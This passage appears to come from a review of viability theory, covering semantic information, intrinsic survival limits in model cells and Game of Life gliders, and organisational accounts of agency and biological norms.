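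The calculation works backwards from the final step, where a state scores 1 if it is within the limits and 0 if it is not. At each earlier step, a state within the limits gets the highest average next score that any action can achieve. This score is the best available probability of surviving the remaining steps.

In their example, the limits allow the states −1, 0 and 1. At each step the controller must add or subtract 1. Noise then adds 1 or subtracts 1, each with a probability of 1 per cent, and otherwise does nothing. From either edge, the controller can move to 0, and noise can't push the system out in that step. The middle state is the only risky one, because from 0 the controller has to move to an edge, and there is a 1 per cent chance that noise then carries the system over it.

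Over 40 steps, the system is at 0 about half the time, so it faces the risk about 20 times and has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving. Doyen and De Lara give 67 per cent, but their formula assumes that a system at 0 usually stays there, which contradicts the rules of their model. The kernel contains all three states if the required probability is 80 per cent, but is empty if it is 90 per cent.

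In *Stochastic reachability of a target tube*, Vinod and Oishi (2018) allow the limits to change from step to step. Their algorithm finds some of the acceptable starting states without a grid, which makes larger systems easier to handle.

A fixed horizon also avoids the problem of ageing, because a healthy animal may have a 95 per cent chance of surviving the next year and a sick one only 20 per cent, even though both will eventually die. But the choice of horizon can change which agent does better. Suppose one agent always lasts 1,000 steps, while another has a 90 per cent chance of failing at once and a 10 per cent chance of lasting 20,000 steps. The first is more likely to survive for 1,000 steps, but the second is more likely to survive for 5,000.

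### Averages over a lifetime

Expected survival time can be calculated without choosing a time horizon. An agent with a 0.1 per cent risk of failure at each step survives for 1,000 steps on average, although half of such agents fail within 693. By this measure, the second agent in the last example ranks higher than the first because it survives for 2,000 steps on average, even though it usually fails at once. Someone who needs a machine to work for a day would prefer the first agent.

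These measures count every living state equally. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, instead use a viability function *V*(*x*, *E*), which measures how far the system is from an irreversible loss of organisation when its own state is *x* and the environment's state is *E*. A policy *π* then has the expected cumulative viability

*J*(*π*) = expected value of ∫₀ᵀ *V*(*x*(*t*), *E*(*t*)) d*t*,

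where *T* is the time horizon. If *V* is 1 in every living state and 0 after death, *J* is the expected survival time up to *T*.

With a graded *V*, a comfortable but short life can outscore a long and precarious one. Suppose *V* is a robot's battery charge, from 0 to 1, and *T* is ten hours. A robot that averages a charge of 0.2 for all ten hours scores 2. Another that stays fully charged for five hours and is then destroyed in a fall scores 5.

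Solé and colleagues define agency as |∂*J*/∂*π*|, the sensitivity of *J* to the policy. This is meant to measure how much a system's own choices affect its continued existence. They regard most artificial systems as low in agency because people can copy, pause or restart them without loss.

A derivative measures only the effect of very small changes, so a definition of agency based on one can imply that a perfectly adapted robot has no agency while a clumsier one has some. Suppose a robot's policy is a steering angle *θ*, and *J* = 10 − *θ*². The derivative is zero at the best angle, *θ* = 0, and nonzero at every other angle. Comparing the robot's policy with a very different one, such as steering at random, would avoid this problem.

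### What is a system's information worth?

A large comparison of this kind is central to Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They measure how much a system's information about its environment contributes to its continued existence. To do this, they scramble the correlation between the two and see how the system fares. They describe three cases:

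- **Rocks in fields, over a year.** Swapping rocks between fields hardly changes how likely they are to crumble into dust, so their correlation with their surroundings has very little value.
- **Hurricanes over the summer Caribbean, over an hour.** A hurricane needs a constant flow of energy from warm ocean to cool air. But if it moves to another place with warm ocean and cool air, it lasts about as long, so its information also has little value.
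- **Food-caching birds in a forest, over a year.** The birds remember where they have hidden food. In a randomly chosen environment their memories no longer match the hiding places, and they are more likely to die. Their information has a high value.

The results depend on the timescale and on which surroundings are included in the swap. Losing its caches would hardly affect a bird's survival over one minute. A hurricane moved over cold water would soon weaken, but the example includes only warm water.

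To make this precise, Kolchinsky and Wolpert need a measure of how well the system is maintaining itself. They use Shannon entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread over possible states. A system that is equally likely to be in any of eight states has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that is certain to be in a particular state has an entropy of 0. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the system is in state *x* at the end of the chosen period, its viability is the negative of its entropy:

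*V* = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

Viability is therefore 0 at best and falls as the system's state becomes less predictable.

A full scrambling replaces the initial joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) of system and environment with the product *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*). In the bird example, the same memories and hiding places occur as often as before, but the memories no longer match the hiding places. The viability value of information is the system's final viability without scrambling minus its final viability with it. The value is negative if the system uses its information badly, like a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

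Some of the correlation may be irrelevant to survival, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider partial scramblings, which remove the system's ability to distinguish certain states of the environment. Among those that leave final viability unchanged, they find the one that preserves the least mutual information (the number of bits that the system's state carries about the environment's state). The preserved bits are the semantic information, and the removed bits are "meaningless".

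In their worked example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five locations, one of which contains food. The agent knows where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. It moves towards the food and can eat it from one location away, but starves if it hasn't eaten within five steps. When the food is in any of the three middle locations, the agent can eat at once, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. These cases have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which gives 1.37 bits of semantic information.

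The value of the agent's information is 22.1 bits of viability, about 9.5 for each bit of information it has. Most of this value comes from assuming that being dead adds 100 bits of entropy, because there are many more ways of being dead than alive. A smaller figure would lower the value but leave the semantic information at 1.37 bits. An agent that moves away from the food also has 1.37 bits of semantic information, with a value of −13.7, because semantic information includes any correlation that affects survival, whether it helps or harms.

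Kolchinsky and Wolpert also compare this value with the energy needed to acquire information. At room temperature, acquiring one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places and the system has time to visit only one, it gets 500,000 fewer joules on average without the bit that identifies the right place.

They propose that the more semantic information a physical system has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent. They leave open whether to use the amount of this information, its value or some other related measure, and suggest that searching for systems with high scores could locate agents. The proposal separates agency from persistence, so a rock that outlasts many generations of birds need not count as more of an agent than they do. Using only the amount of semantic information would rank the food-avoiding agent equal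 to the food-seeking one, so the value of the information seems the better choice for a theory based on survival.

### Does low entropy mean that a system is alive?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose entropy partly because it limits the probability that a system is in any small set of states. If there are |*X*| possible states and |*A*| of them are viable, the probability of being in a viable one is at most about

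(log₂|*X*| − *S*) / (log₂|*X*| − log₂|*A*|),

where *S* is the entropy. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, 2¹⁰ viable ones and an entropy of 91 bits, the limit is 9/90, or 10 per cent. Real organisms are far more improbable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2⁴⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

High entropy therefore rules out a high chance of being alive, but low entropy doesn't guarantee one. A system certain to end in one dead state has an entropy of 0 and the highest possible viability, while a living animal equally likely to be in any of 1,024 healthy states has a viability of −10. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a low-entropy distribution may give little probability to the viable set. They also note that staying at low entropy doesn't ensure that a system keeps its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros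 both have low entropy.

The 100 bits of extra entropy solve this problem in the food-seeking model, where a dead agent instantly reaches equilibrium. But McShaffrey and Beer point out that a real organism stops functioning long before it reaches thermal equilibrium with its surroundings. An entropy measure may therefore barely distinguish a recently dead body from a living one.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss several other viability functions. The most direct is the probability of being in the viable set. It avoids counting a predictable corpse as viable, but someone has to specify the set, and doing that for even *E. coli* is extremely difficult. Another is the distance from thermodynamic equilibrium, measured by how much work the system could do on its way there. But an open system may have no equilibrium distribution to compare with, as with a Bénard cell, a pattern of circulation in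 a fluid that is hot on one side and cold on the other. A third is the flow of probability between states, which avoids this difficulty, but more flow doesn't necessarily mean better self-maintenance.

The small thermostat from earlier shows how much the choice matters. Suppose it starts at a random point in its four-state cycle, with a good range of 20 to 22 °C. The heater is always on at 20, always off at 22, and equally likely to be on or off at 21, so its state carries half a bit of information about the room. Scrambling this correlation creates a 25 per cent chance that the heater starts off at 20 or on at 22, in which case the room leaves its range on the next step. The information therefore raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, and partial scrambling shows that the whole half-bit is needed.

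Negative entropy would give the same information no value, because the heater is equally likely to be on or off with or without scrambling, and the formula does not include the room. This makes it a poor measure when the good set restricts the environment.

Scrambling also handles the earlier case of the thermostat with a cut wire, which counts as a good regulator in mild weather. Scrambling the thermostat's information doesn't affect the room, so that information has no value.

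Checking whether a system is in range at the final step can give a different result from checking every step. After scrambling, the room may leave its range on the first step but is back by the second, so checking only the second step would miss the failure. For an organism that dies on leaving its viable set, the two measures agree because it can't come back.

### How accurately must a forager sense its food?

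*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to an agent that has to keep finding food. The agent moves at constant speed, burning fuel, and dies when its fuel runs out. It can detect food within 4 units and collect it within 1 unit, and each item refills a tenth of its tank. It starts with half a tank in a square 100 units wide, which contains about 1,000 items of food that decay and reappear elsewhere. Its viability is its expected lifetime, measured in multiples of the time a full tank lasts.

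Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the agent's information by adding a random error to the direction in which it detects food. A noise level *η* allows errors of up to 180*η* degrees either way, so the sensor gives log₂(1/*η*) bits about the direction. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

Small sensing errors made almost no difference to how long the agent lived. An agent with good sensing lived for about 15 full tanks on average, while Sowinski and colleagues' formula gives about 0.83 for one with no sense of direction. Average lifetime began to fall at a noise level of about 0.08, where the sensor supplies about 3.6 bits. They call this point the semantic threshold.

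The threshold follows from geometry. When food is 4 units away, an agent that is off course by up to 14.5 degrees still passes within 1 unit of it, close enough to collect it. With larger errors, it sometimes misses. The threshold therefore depends on the ratio of the two distances, but not on the agent's speed or fuel consumption. It was the same for four search strategies, including random walks. The total value of the information, however, depends on the surroundings. If food is plentiful enough for the agent's speed, even an agent with no sense of direction can survive almost indefinitely.

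However, any error in the angle reduces viability slightly, because the agent travels further to reach its food. If semantic information has to preserve viability exactly, it must include every decimal place of the angle, so the total is infinite. The figure of 3.6 bits makes sense only if a small loss of viability is acceptable.

In *Semantic Information in MC*, Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024) study a more realistic searcher, a simulated bacterium that compares the food nearby with what it sensed one step earlier. It starts with a weight of 1, loses 0.05 at each step and gains 0.2 from each meal, up to a maximum of 1. Without food it dies after 20 steps. The food source moves at regular intervals, and they find that the amount of information the bacterium can use to survive depends strongly on conditions like these.

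Evidence for similar thresholds elsewhere is weaker. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, list a model of a planet regulated by its plant life as another example. But *Exo-Daisy World* (2024), a study of such a model, did not include a full scrambling analysis, so it does not claim a strict semantic threshold. It found that viability levelled off as the correlation between life and planet increased, but this does not show that the correlation caused the survival.

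Bartlett and colleagues also describe a case in which every bit of information increases growth. Suppose each season is equally likely to be wet or dry, and each seed can grow only in the kind of season it is suited to. Without a forecast, the best strategy is to produce half of each kind, so half the seeds are wasted each season. A perfect forecast provides one bit and doubles the population's growth every season. More generally, the mutual information between a cue and the environment determines how much the cue can raise the maximum growth rate.

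These studies differ on where the viability function comes from. Bartlett and colleagues say that it emerges from the system's own dynamics, and Sowinski and colleagues also call it endogenous. But in 2018 Kolchinsky, a co-author of both papers, wrote with Wolpert that the scientist chooses it. The 2018 description fits the forager better, because its modellers decided that it dies when its fuel runs out and chose to measure its viability by average lifetime.

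The method can also measure information that helps to kill a cell. In *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory*, Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues (2025) model a cancer cell whose viability falls from 1 towards 0 as it absorbs drug particles. Raising the release rate by 37 per cent, from 2,909 to 4,000 particles per second, lowers the cell's viability by only 0.01. Lekić and colleagues treat this difference as negligible and conclude that effective treatment needs 2,909 particles per second, which corresponds to 2.135 bits per second.

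The result helps in choosing a dose, but it doesn't show that information kills the cell, because a higher release rate delivers more drug as well as more information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling, by contrast, changes only the correlation. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) distinguishes information that is merely present, information that a causal mechanism can transmit, and information whose use contributes to a function. To show that the cell's death depends on information, an experiment would have to keep the total dose the same and scramble its timing.

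## Can survival limits be derived from how a system works?

The limits in McShaffrey and Beer's model cell, such as the minimum concentration of 0.1, are extrinsic, meaning the modeller imposes them. Nothing in the cell's equations changes at 0.1, so the modeller could move the limit without altering anything else. *Intrinsic Viability in the Game of Life*, a summary of a research project, notes that with extrinsic limits the observer decides what counts as death, perhaps without realising it.

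An intrinsic limit follows from how the system works. Barandiaran and Egbert imagine a cell whose reactions speed up as it warms. Above 57 °C it can't release its waste fast enough, so it bursts. A cell with different reactions would have a different limit, and someone who knew the reactions could calculate it without seeing a cell burst.

### Organisation, closure and precariousness

"Organisation" here is a term from the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s. A cell constantly replaces its molecules but remains the same cell. Maturana and Varela therefore distinguished its structure, which is made up of the components it has at a given moment, from its organisation, the relations between processes that persist as the components change. In an autopoietic system, the processes produce the components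 that keep those processes going, including a boundary that separates the system from its surroundings. In *E. coli*, for example, some reactions make the enzymes that other reactions need, and others make the lipids of the membrane, which keeps the cell's contents from diffusing away.

Such a network is operationally closed, meaning that its processes depend on and sustain one another, though it can still take in food and release waste. The system is also precarious, because it lasts only while the network keeps running and otherwise decays into the material it is made of. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) argue that only a precarious system can have an intrinsic limit, because an individual can end only if it is made of something that can persist without it.

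On this account, a cell dies when its organisation breaks down. The difficulty is to work out which states those are.

### A chemical that needs enough of itself

Barandiaran and Egbert reduce a cell's metabolism to one chemical, *A*, that makes more of itself from food, *F*. Its concentration obeys

d*A*/d*t* = *k*₁*FA*²/2 − *k*₂*A*³/6 − *k*₃*A*,

with *k*₁ = 1, *k*₂ = 0.45 and *k*₃ = 1. The first term is production, in which two molecules of *A* turn a molecule of food into a third *A*. The second is the reverse reaction, which turns three molecules of *A* back into two and a molecule of food. The third is decay into waste.

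If the food concentration stays at 1.4, *A* has three equilibria, at 0, about 1.76 and about 7.57. Production depends on the square of *A*, so it is slower than decay when there is little *A*. At *A* = 1, the concentration falls by about 0.38 per time unit. At *A* = 3, it rises by about 1.28 per time unit, and it keeps rising until the reverse reaction, which depends on the cube of *A*, stops the increase at about 7.57. The equilibrium at 1.76 is unstable and separates the cells that recover from those that decline to nothing.

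With less food, the two upper equilibria move closer together. They meet when

*F* = (2/*k*₁) √(2*k*₂*k*₃/3),

which is about 1.09. Below this level every cell declines, however much *A* it starts with. If *A* decayed one and a half times as fast, the minimum would rise to about 1.34. No one has to reset this limit when the chemistry changes, as McShaffrey and Beer would have to reset their 0.1.

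Barandiaran and Egbert count a cell as dead when *A* is zero, and divide the living states into three regions:

- In the viable region, the cell will stay alive if the food concentration doesn't change. At *F* = 1.4, it needs more than 1.76 of *A*.
- In the precarious region, the cell is alive but will die unless the food concentration rises in time.
- In the terminal region, the cell is still alive, but no possible rise in food can come soon enough to save it.

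The equation determines the border of the viable region but not that of the terminal region. Any cell with some *A* left would recover with enough food. At *A* = 0.1, a food concentration just above 20 would be enough. A terminal region exists only if something limits how quickly *F* can rise. Barandiaran and Egbert suggest that the permeability of the cell's membrane could do this, but their model has no membrane.

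The equation also doesn't give a time at which a cell dies. When *A* is small, it shrinks by nearly the same proportion in each unit of time, so it approaches zero without reaching it. A modeller would have to add a cut-off, which would again be an extrinsic limit.

### Scoring behaviour by what the cell needs

Barandiaran and Egbert wanted a standard that, unlike a good set, comes in degrees, so that a cell can be in more or less trouble and can fail without dying. Their normative field assigns each precarious state the smallest steady increase in food that would get the cell into the viable region before it is too late. The field is zero within that region.

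The field is easier to picture if we suppose that the food concentration is 1 and can jump instantly. A cell with 3 units of *A* will recover if the concentration jumps to just above 1.12, but a cell with 1 unit needs more than 2.15. In the model the concentration rises gradually, which further disadvantages the second cell because it has less time.

The model puts the cell in a two-dimensional space with the most food in the middle, so that the cell can affect its food supply by moving. The cell swims roughly as *E. coli* does, in straight runs interrupted by tumbles that point it in a random direction. It runs when the food concentration seems to be rising and tumbles when it seems to be falling, though random sensing errors sometimes make it choose wrongly. This movement along a chemical gradient is called chemotaxis. Behaviour follows the norm if its effect on the cell's state correlates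 positively with the normative field, and goes against the norm if the correlation is negative.

Barandiaran and Egbert show three typical cells. The first starts in the precarious region, heads towards the food, turns away for a while and then reaches the viable region. It later leaves that region briefly before returning for good. They count both detours as mistakes, though neither is fatal. The second cell moves slightly the wrong way at first, then turns towards the food too late and dies. Its final behaviour follows the norm in direction but not in amount. The third cell stays alive in the viable region.

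They also study a cell that swims straight towards the food, covering the remaining distance at a rate of 10 per cent per time unit. The food concentration peaks at 2. Suppose two such cells start where the concentration is 1, one with 5 units of *A* and the other with 2. Both would die if they stayed there. According to the equations, the first cell's *A* falls to about 4.4 before the richer food reverses the decline. By the time the second cell reaches a concentration of about 1.2, its *A* has dropped below 1.09, which is too little for recovery even at the peak. The first cell starts in what Barandiaran and Egbert call the adaptive region and the second in the futile region. A faster swimmer or a steeper gradient would move the border between these regions.

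### Making adaptivity measurable

The normative field was partly a response to Ezequiel Di Paolo's 2005 concept of adaptivity. He defined an adaptive system as one that can regulate its own states and its relation to the environment. When the system is close enough to the viability boundary, it distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the boundary from those that lead away, and it acts to weaken or reverse those that lead towards it. As a result, its future states do not reach the boundary while moving outwards.

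Barandiaran and Egbert thought this the most complete definition available but too vague to measure. It doesn't specify how close is close enough, how to define a tendency, or whether there is more than one kind of boundary. In their model, a tendency is the direction in which *A* would change if the food concentration stayed the same. A cell needs to act as soon as it is in the precarious region, so the model needs no separate measure of closeness. The model also has several boundaries, and a cell can cross the one around the viable region and come back.

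But their cell does not meet the part of the definition about distinguishing tendencies. It responds only to food and would swim the same way whether it was thriving or starving, which works because more food is always better in the model. Barandiaran and Egbert call such norm-following blind, and suggest making the cell's swimming depend on *A* as well, just as many bacteria move in response to their own metabolism. They argue that a cell could respond to its own viability in this way only if the limit is intrinsic. *A* behaves differently on the two sides of an intrinsic limit, so the cell has something to respond to, whereas an extrinsic limit makes no difference to the chemistry.

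Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, disputes that models of this type have intrinsic limits. Their equations describe an organisation that the modeller has specified in advance, so it can't disintegrate. When *A* reaches zero, the equation still holds and *A* stays at zero. Barandiaran and Egbert concede that one self-producing reaction isn't enough to make a biological individual. Their model shows that chemistry can determine how much food a cell needs, but it contains only two concentrations, so it can't show where the cell begins and ends.

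### A glider and the processes that maintain it

Beer and colleagues chose a system that can break up, the glider in mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every step, an off square turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and an on square stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on. All other squares are off at the next step. The rule applies only to individual squares, but some larger patterns persist. A glider is a group of five on squares that returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. It often breaks up if it runs into other on squares.

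The glider also needs a boundary. Beer had earlier proposed counting the off squares that touch the five on squares as part of the glider, since any outside influence has to pass through them. The glider then has 22 squares. It has two basic shapes, each with eight possible orientations, so there are 16 configurations.

Beer and colleagues derive its survival limits in four steps:

1. They list the processes that make up a glider. A process works like a chemical reaction, with a square and its eight neighbours as the ingredients and the square's next state as the product. There is one process for each of the 22 squares in each of the 16 configurations, or 352 in total. One process enables another if its product is among the other's ingredients, which gives 5,912 dependencies. Some ingredients of the processes at the edge lie outside the glider, so the list leaves them open.
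2. They work out where the processes are in relation to one another. The network records only what enables what, but each dependency specifies which of the nine positions a product fills. An algorithm can therefore fit the processes together like a jigsaw puzzle, and it arrives at 16 arrangements.
3. They replace each arrangement with the glider configuration it represents, and merge all the dependencies that belong to the same change of configuration into one arrow. The result is the interaction graph, in which each arrow stands for all the surroundings that produce a particular change without destroying the glider.
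4. They use the graph to sort every possible combination of a glider and its nearby surroundings into those that it survives and those that it doesn't.

Of the 352 processes, 32 enable nothing else in the network. They correspond to squares the glider leaves behind as it moves, which Beer and colleagues compare to waste. The other 320 form the operationally closed part.

The interaction graph has 48 arrows. The glider has four ways of surviving the next step in one of its two shapes and two ways in the other. For each shape, one of these ways also occurs in an empty grid. Beer had found the same graph ten years earlier by testing a glider's response to every possible disturbance, and this agreement is good evidence that the derivation works.

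### How much of the region is safe

The last step involves 78 squares: the 22 that make up the glider, an inner ring of 24 around it, and an outer ring of 32 around that. The outer ring matters because the glider moves into some squares of the inner ring, and the next state of those squares depends partly on the outer ring. There are 2⁷⁸ ways to fill all the squares.

| Contents of the 78 squares | Number of configurations |
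|---|---|
| A glider that survives the next step | about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| A glider that perishes at the next step | about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| No glider in the centre | about 3.0 × 10²³ |

The viability region consists of the configurations in the first two rows. Only about 0.13 per cent of them are safe for even one step. This percentage counts every possible surrounding equally, and most are a random jumble with about half the squares on, whereas a glider in an empty grid never breaks up.

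The percentage may also be approximate. Both glider counts are exact multiples of 2³², the number of ways to fill the outer ring, which suggests that the calculation left out the outer ring's effect on survival.

The safe configurations are those that would remain after one round of the deletion procedure for regulating sets. A second round would need a third ring of squares, because influences travel one square per step. The result identifies which gliders survive the next step, but not which survive forever. Beer and colleagues suggest combining the glider with a complete environment and applying viability space decomposition to find what happens to it in the long term.

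The glider's region differs from those with extrinsic limits in two ways. First, McShaffrey and Beer's model cell can touch its viability boundary and turn back, but a glider on its boundary always perishes at the next step, because Beer and colleagues define the boundary as the configurations that lead to this outcome. Second, Ashby's essential variables are a fixed list of properties of the organism, whereas the squares that matter for a glider change from step to step and include some in its surroundings. Whether a glider is about to perish therefore depends on the joint state of the glider and its surroundings, although whether it exists now depends only on its own 22 squares.

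### Deciding when a glider has gone

Once Beer and colleagues have defined a glider, its survival limits follow from the rule of the Game of Life. But they acknowledge that the definition depends partly on the observer. They count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation, even for a single step. If they allowed it to break up and re-form immediately, the safe part of the region and its boundary would change.

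Gaul gives an example from a related grid world, in which a square block of 36 squares that are all on can persist unchanged. A disturbance from outside may turn on two more squares at the block's edge, and one step later the block is back to normal. An observer can describe this as one block being damaged and then recovering, or as one block dying and another being born. Gaul argues that the theory of autopoiesis doesn't settle which description is correct.

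Someone who discovers an organisation by watching has a similar choice. A glider crossing an empty grid goes through only four of its 16 configurations. If an observer took those four to be the whole organisation, a disturbance that changed the glider's direction would count as its death. Gaul includes all rotations and reflections of the configurations seen in an empty grid, which is a natural choice but not the only possible one.

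These decisions leave less room for arbitrariness than an extrinsic limit does. An observer can set the lowest survivable concentration at any number, but once they have defined a glider, they cannot choose which of the 2⁷⁸ configurations will destroy it.

### From grids towards cells

Gaul also does the reverse calculation, starting with an organisation and finding the update rules under which it could persist in empty surroundings. Out of a large family of similar rules, only the Game of Life's own rule works for a glider travelling in one direction, while a block of four "on" squares can persist under many of them. Gaul suggests thinking of the rule as something like temperature, which affects how readily reactions occur. The calculation would then resemble finding the temperatures at which a cell can live, as in the example of the cell that bursts above 57 °C.

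In 2024, Beer and colleagues did not know how to extend their method to continuous systems, in which the processes can't be listed one by one. Gaul has since partly extended it. In his models, each square responds to a larger neighbourhood than in the Game of Life. As the neighbourhood contains more and more squares, the grid approaches RealLife, a world with continuous space. The network of processes becomes infinite, and Gaul represents it with a graphon, a mathematical object that is the limit of ever larger networks. He derives viability regions for a stationary block and for a pattern that moves without changing shape. He has evidence but no proof that the finite networks converge to the infinite one.

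Time in RealLife still advances in steps. Its components stay in place and last only one step, whereas the molecules in a living cell diffuse and can react much later. No one has yet derived a viability region in this way for a model with realistic chemistry.

### Can a system steer away from its own limits?

Beer and colleagues think that the glider raises a problem for Di Paolo's notion of adaptivity. The squares of the outer ring help determine whether the glider will survive, but they can't affect it until two steps later, so it can't detect whether it is on its viability boundary. This is less of a problem for organisms, which can often sense a proxy for the boundary instead. Barandiaran and Egbert's cell, for example, swims to safety by sensing food. Beer and colleagues accept that an agent can stay viable by sensing a suitable proxy, although such behaviour may be more fragile.

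Gaul objects more generally that an intrinsic viability region already takes account of everything the system can do, so the system can't then do something extra to change its fate. With the food supply held fixed, both cells that start at a food concentration of 1 are heading for death, and the one with 5 units of *A* saves itself by swimming. But once swimming is part of the dynamics, that cell was going to survive from the start. On this view, calling a system adaptive means only that it avoids situations that an observer has judged would otherwise kill it.

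The first description separates the part of the cell that swims from the part that needs food. Barandiaran and Moreno argued in 2008 that adaptivity requires this kind of separation, with a regulatory subsystem partly decoupled from the rest of the metabolism. Gaul replies that such a division may help an observer explain the behaviour but should not determine the system's viability.

In some organisms, though, movement can be physically separated from self-maintenance. *E. coli* mutants without working flagella can't swim but still grow, so a biologist can measure how long a bacterium survives with and without swimming. The difference in survival is a fact about the bacterium, even though the biologist chose which part to disable. No similar experiment is possible with a glider, because the processes that move it also maintain it.

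## Does staying alive give an agent goals of its own?

Flagella help a bacterium survive, and an oil pump helps a car's engine last, but hardly anyone would conclude that the engine has its own goal of lasting. Some philosophers and artificial life researchers think the bacterium is different because it has to keep acting to exist. If they are right, some agents have goals that no designer or observer gave them.

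### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent. The first is individuality, meaning that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. An observer can group a desk, a lamp and a pen as a "workplace", but nothing in those objects makes them a single system. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell doesn't need an observer to draw its boundary because its own reactions build its membrane.

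The second condition is that the agent must be an active source of its interactions. Supplying the energy is the wrong test, since a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. Statistical measures of influence also have trouble telling a diver from someone who falls off the same cliff, because gravity dominates both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues instead require the agent to change the terms on which it interacts with its environment, as the diver does by jumping. If *x* is the agent's state and *y* the environment's, then

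d*x*/d*t* = *F*(*x*, *y*), d*y*/d*t* = *G*(*x*, *y*), Δ*p* = *H*(*x*),

where *F* and *G* both depend on a set of background conditions, and *p* stands for some of those conditions. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. The third applies only at certain times, when the agent changes *p*. This gives a reason to call one side the agent, which the definition of a good regulator does not, though Barandiaran and colleagues say that their account of such changes is incomplete.

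The third condition, normativity, is that the agent must regulate its interactions according to a norm that comes from its own organisation. A Parkinson's tremor starts in the patient's body but isn't regulated by any norm of the patient's, so it isn't an action.

| System | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does the interaction meet its own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no |
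| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the cell benefits |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes |
| Bacterium that swims according to its metabolic needs | yes | yes | yes |

Only the bacterium counts as an agent here. The kitten is an agent in other interactions, because the definition applies to each kind of interaction separately. Barandiaran and Egbert concede that their model cell might fail the second condition, since the food around it entirely determines how it swims.

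The full definition describes an organisation that could produce all three properties. Under this definition, an agent is a precarious network of processes that sustain one another, like a cell in the theory of autopoiesis. The network needs certain conditions in its environment, and it adjusts its interactions in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. Barandiaran and colleagues think living things meet this definition whenever they have to regulate their surroundings, but they allow for agents that are not alive.

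### Something at stake

Barandiaran and Egbert base the third condition on a reply to David Hume, who held that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. They find the reply in Immanuel Kant, who looked for norms in the conditions that make a thing possible. They use the rule against lying as an example. If everyone lied all the time, communication would be impossible, so truthfulness is a condition of the practice the rule governs.

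The philosopher Hans Jonas applied similar reasoning to organisms in 1968. Unlike a rock, an organism lasts only as long as it keeps replacing its own material. If that activity fails badly enough, the organism no longer exists. Jonas concluded that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal." A broken coffee machine is a loss for its owner, but a bacterium that can't find food dies, and in that sense the failure is one for the bacterium itself.

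Saying that something is good or bad "for" a bacterium doesn't mean that the bacterium cares what happens to it. In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands (2025) make this objection to theories on which simple organisms evaluate their own situation. If an evaluation is a physical change in the organism, and such changes must themselves be evaluated, the evaluations never end. If the evaluation is just a blind mechanism, it is unclear what describing it in terms of meaning adds.

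Barandiaran and Egbert can avoid this regress because they treat norms as "virtual" rather than as something inside the organism. On their account, a norm consists in what would happen to the system under various conditions and what it would have to do to avoid death. So a bacterium can fail by its own standard without judging anything. But this means the argument from Jonas supports a weaker conclusion than the phrase "something at stake" suggests. The standard concerns the bacterium's own continuation, whether or not that continuation matters to the bacterium.

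*Beyond Control* (2026) describes a dispute between researchers who put purpose at the core of the theory and those who expect mathematical analysis of dynamical systems to replace it.

### Norms from evolutionary history

In the main rival theory, the selected-effects account, biological norms are also real but come from evolutionary history. According to its best-known defender, the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a trait's function is whatever earlier versions of it did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts are for pumping blood, not for making noise, because pumping helped animals leave offspring. On the organisational account, the function came first, and selection favoured hearts because they were already doing something the rest of the body needed.

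The two accounts disagree about a newly formed protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell. *Organizational accounts of malfunction* (Barandiaran, 2025) describes a minimal one with three chemicals, *A*, *B* and *C*. *A* turns into *B* and waste, *B* turns into *C* and a membrane molecule, and *C* combines with food to make two molecules of *A*. Each cycle doubles the initial amount of *A* and adds to the membrane that holds the cell together. If such a cell formed today with no ancestors, its membrane would have a function on the organisational account, and a leak would be a failure. To be an agent, the cell would also have to regulate its exchanges, perhaps by pumping ions across the membrane. On the selected-effects account, the membrane would have no function unless the cell had a long ancestry, even though the same leak would kill an identical cell with or without one. A defender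 of selected effects can call the new cell's membrane useful without saying that it is *for* anything, but this distinction doesn't affect how either cell lives or dies.

The selected-effects account handles broken organs more easily. It counts a heart that has never pumped properly as defective, because pumping is what selection favoured in other hearts. The organisational account can't define a heart's function as whatever that heart does, because then no heart could malfunction. Barandiaran's answer is that the liver, the lungs and the other organs rely on blood arriving at a certain rate. A heart that pumps too slowly is "subfunctional", one that works against what the body needs is "malfunctional", and one that has no effect is "nonfunctional". This works well for hearts but less well for an eye that has been blind from birth, because the person's other organs and habits have developed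 without sight, and it is hard to say what now relies on the eye. The selected-effects account still clearly classes the eye as defective, because selection favoured eyes that see.

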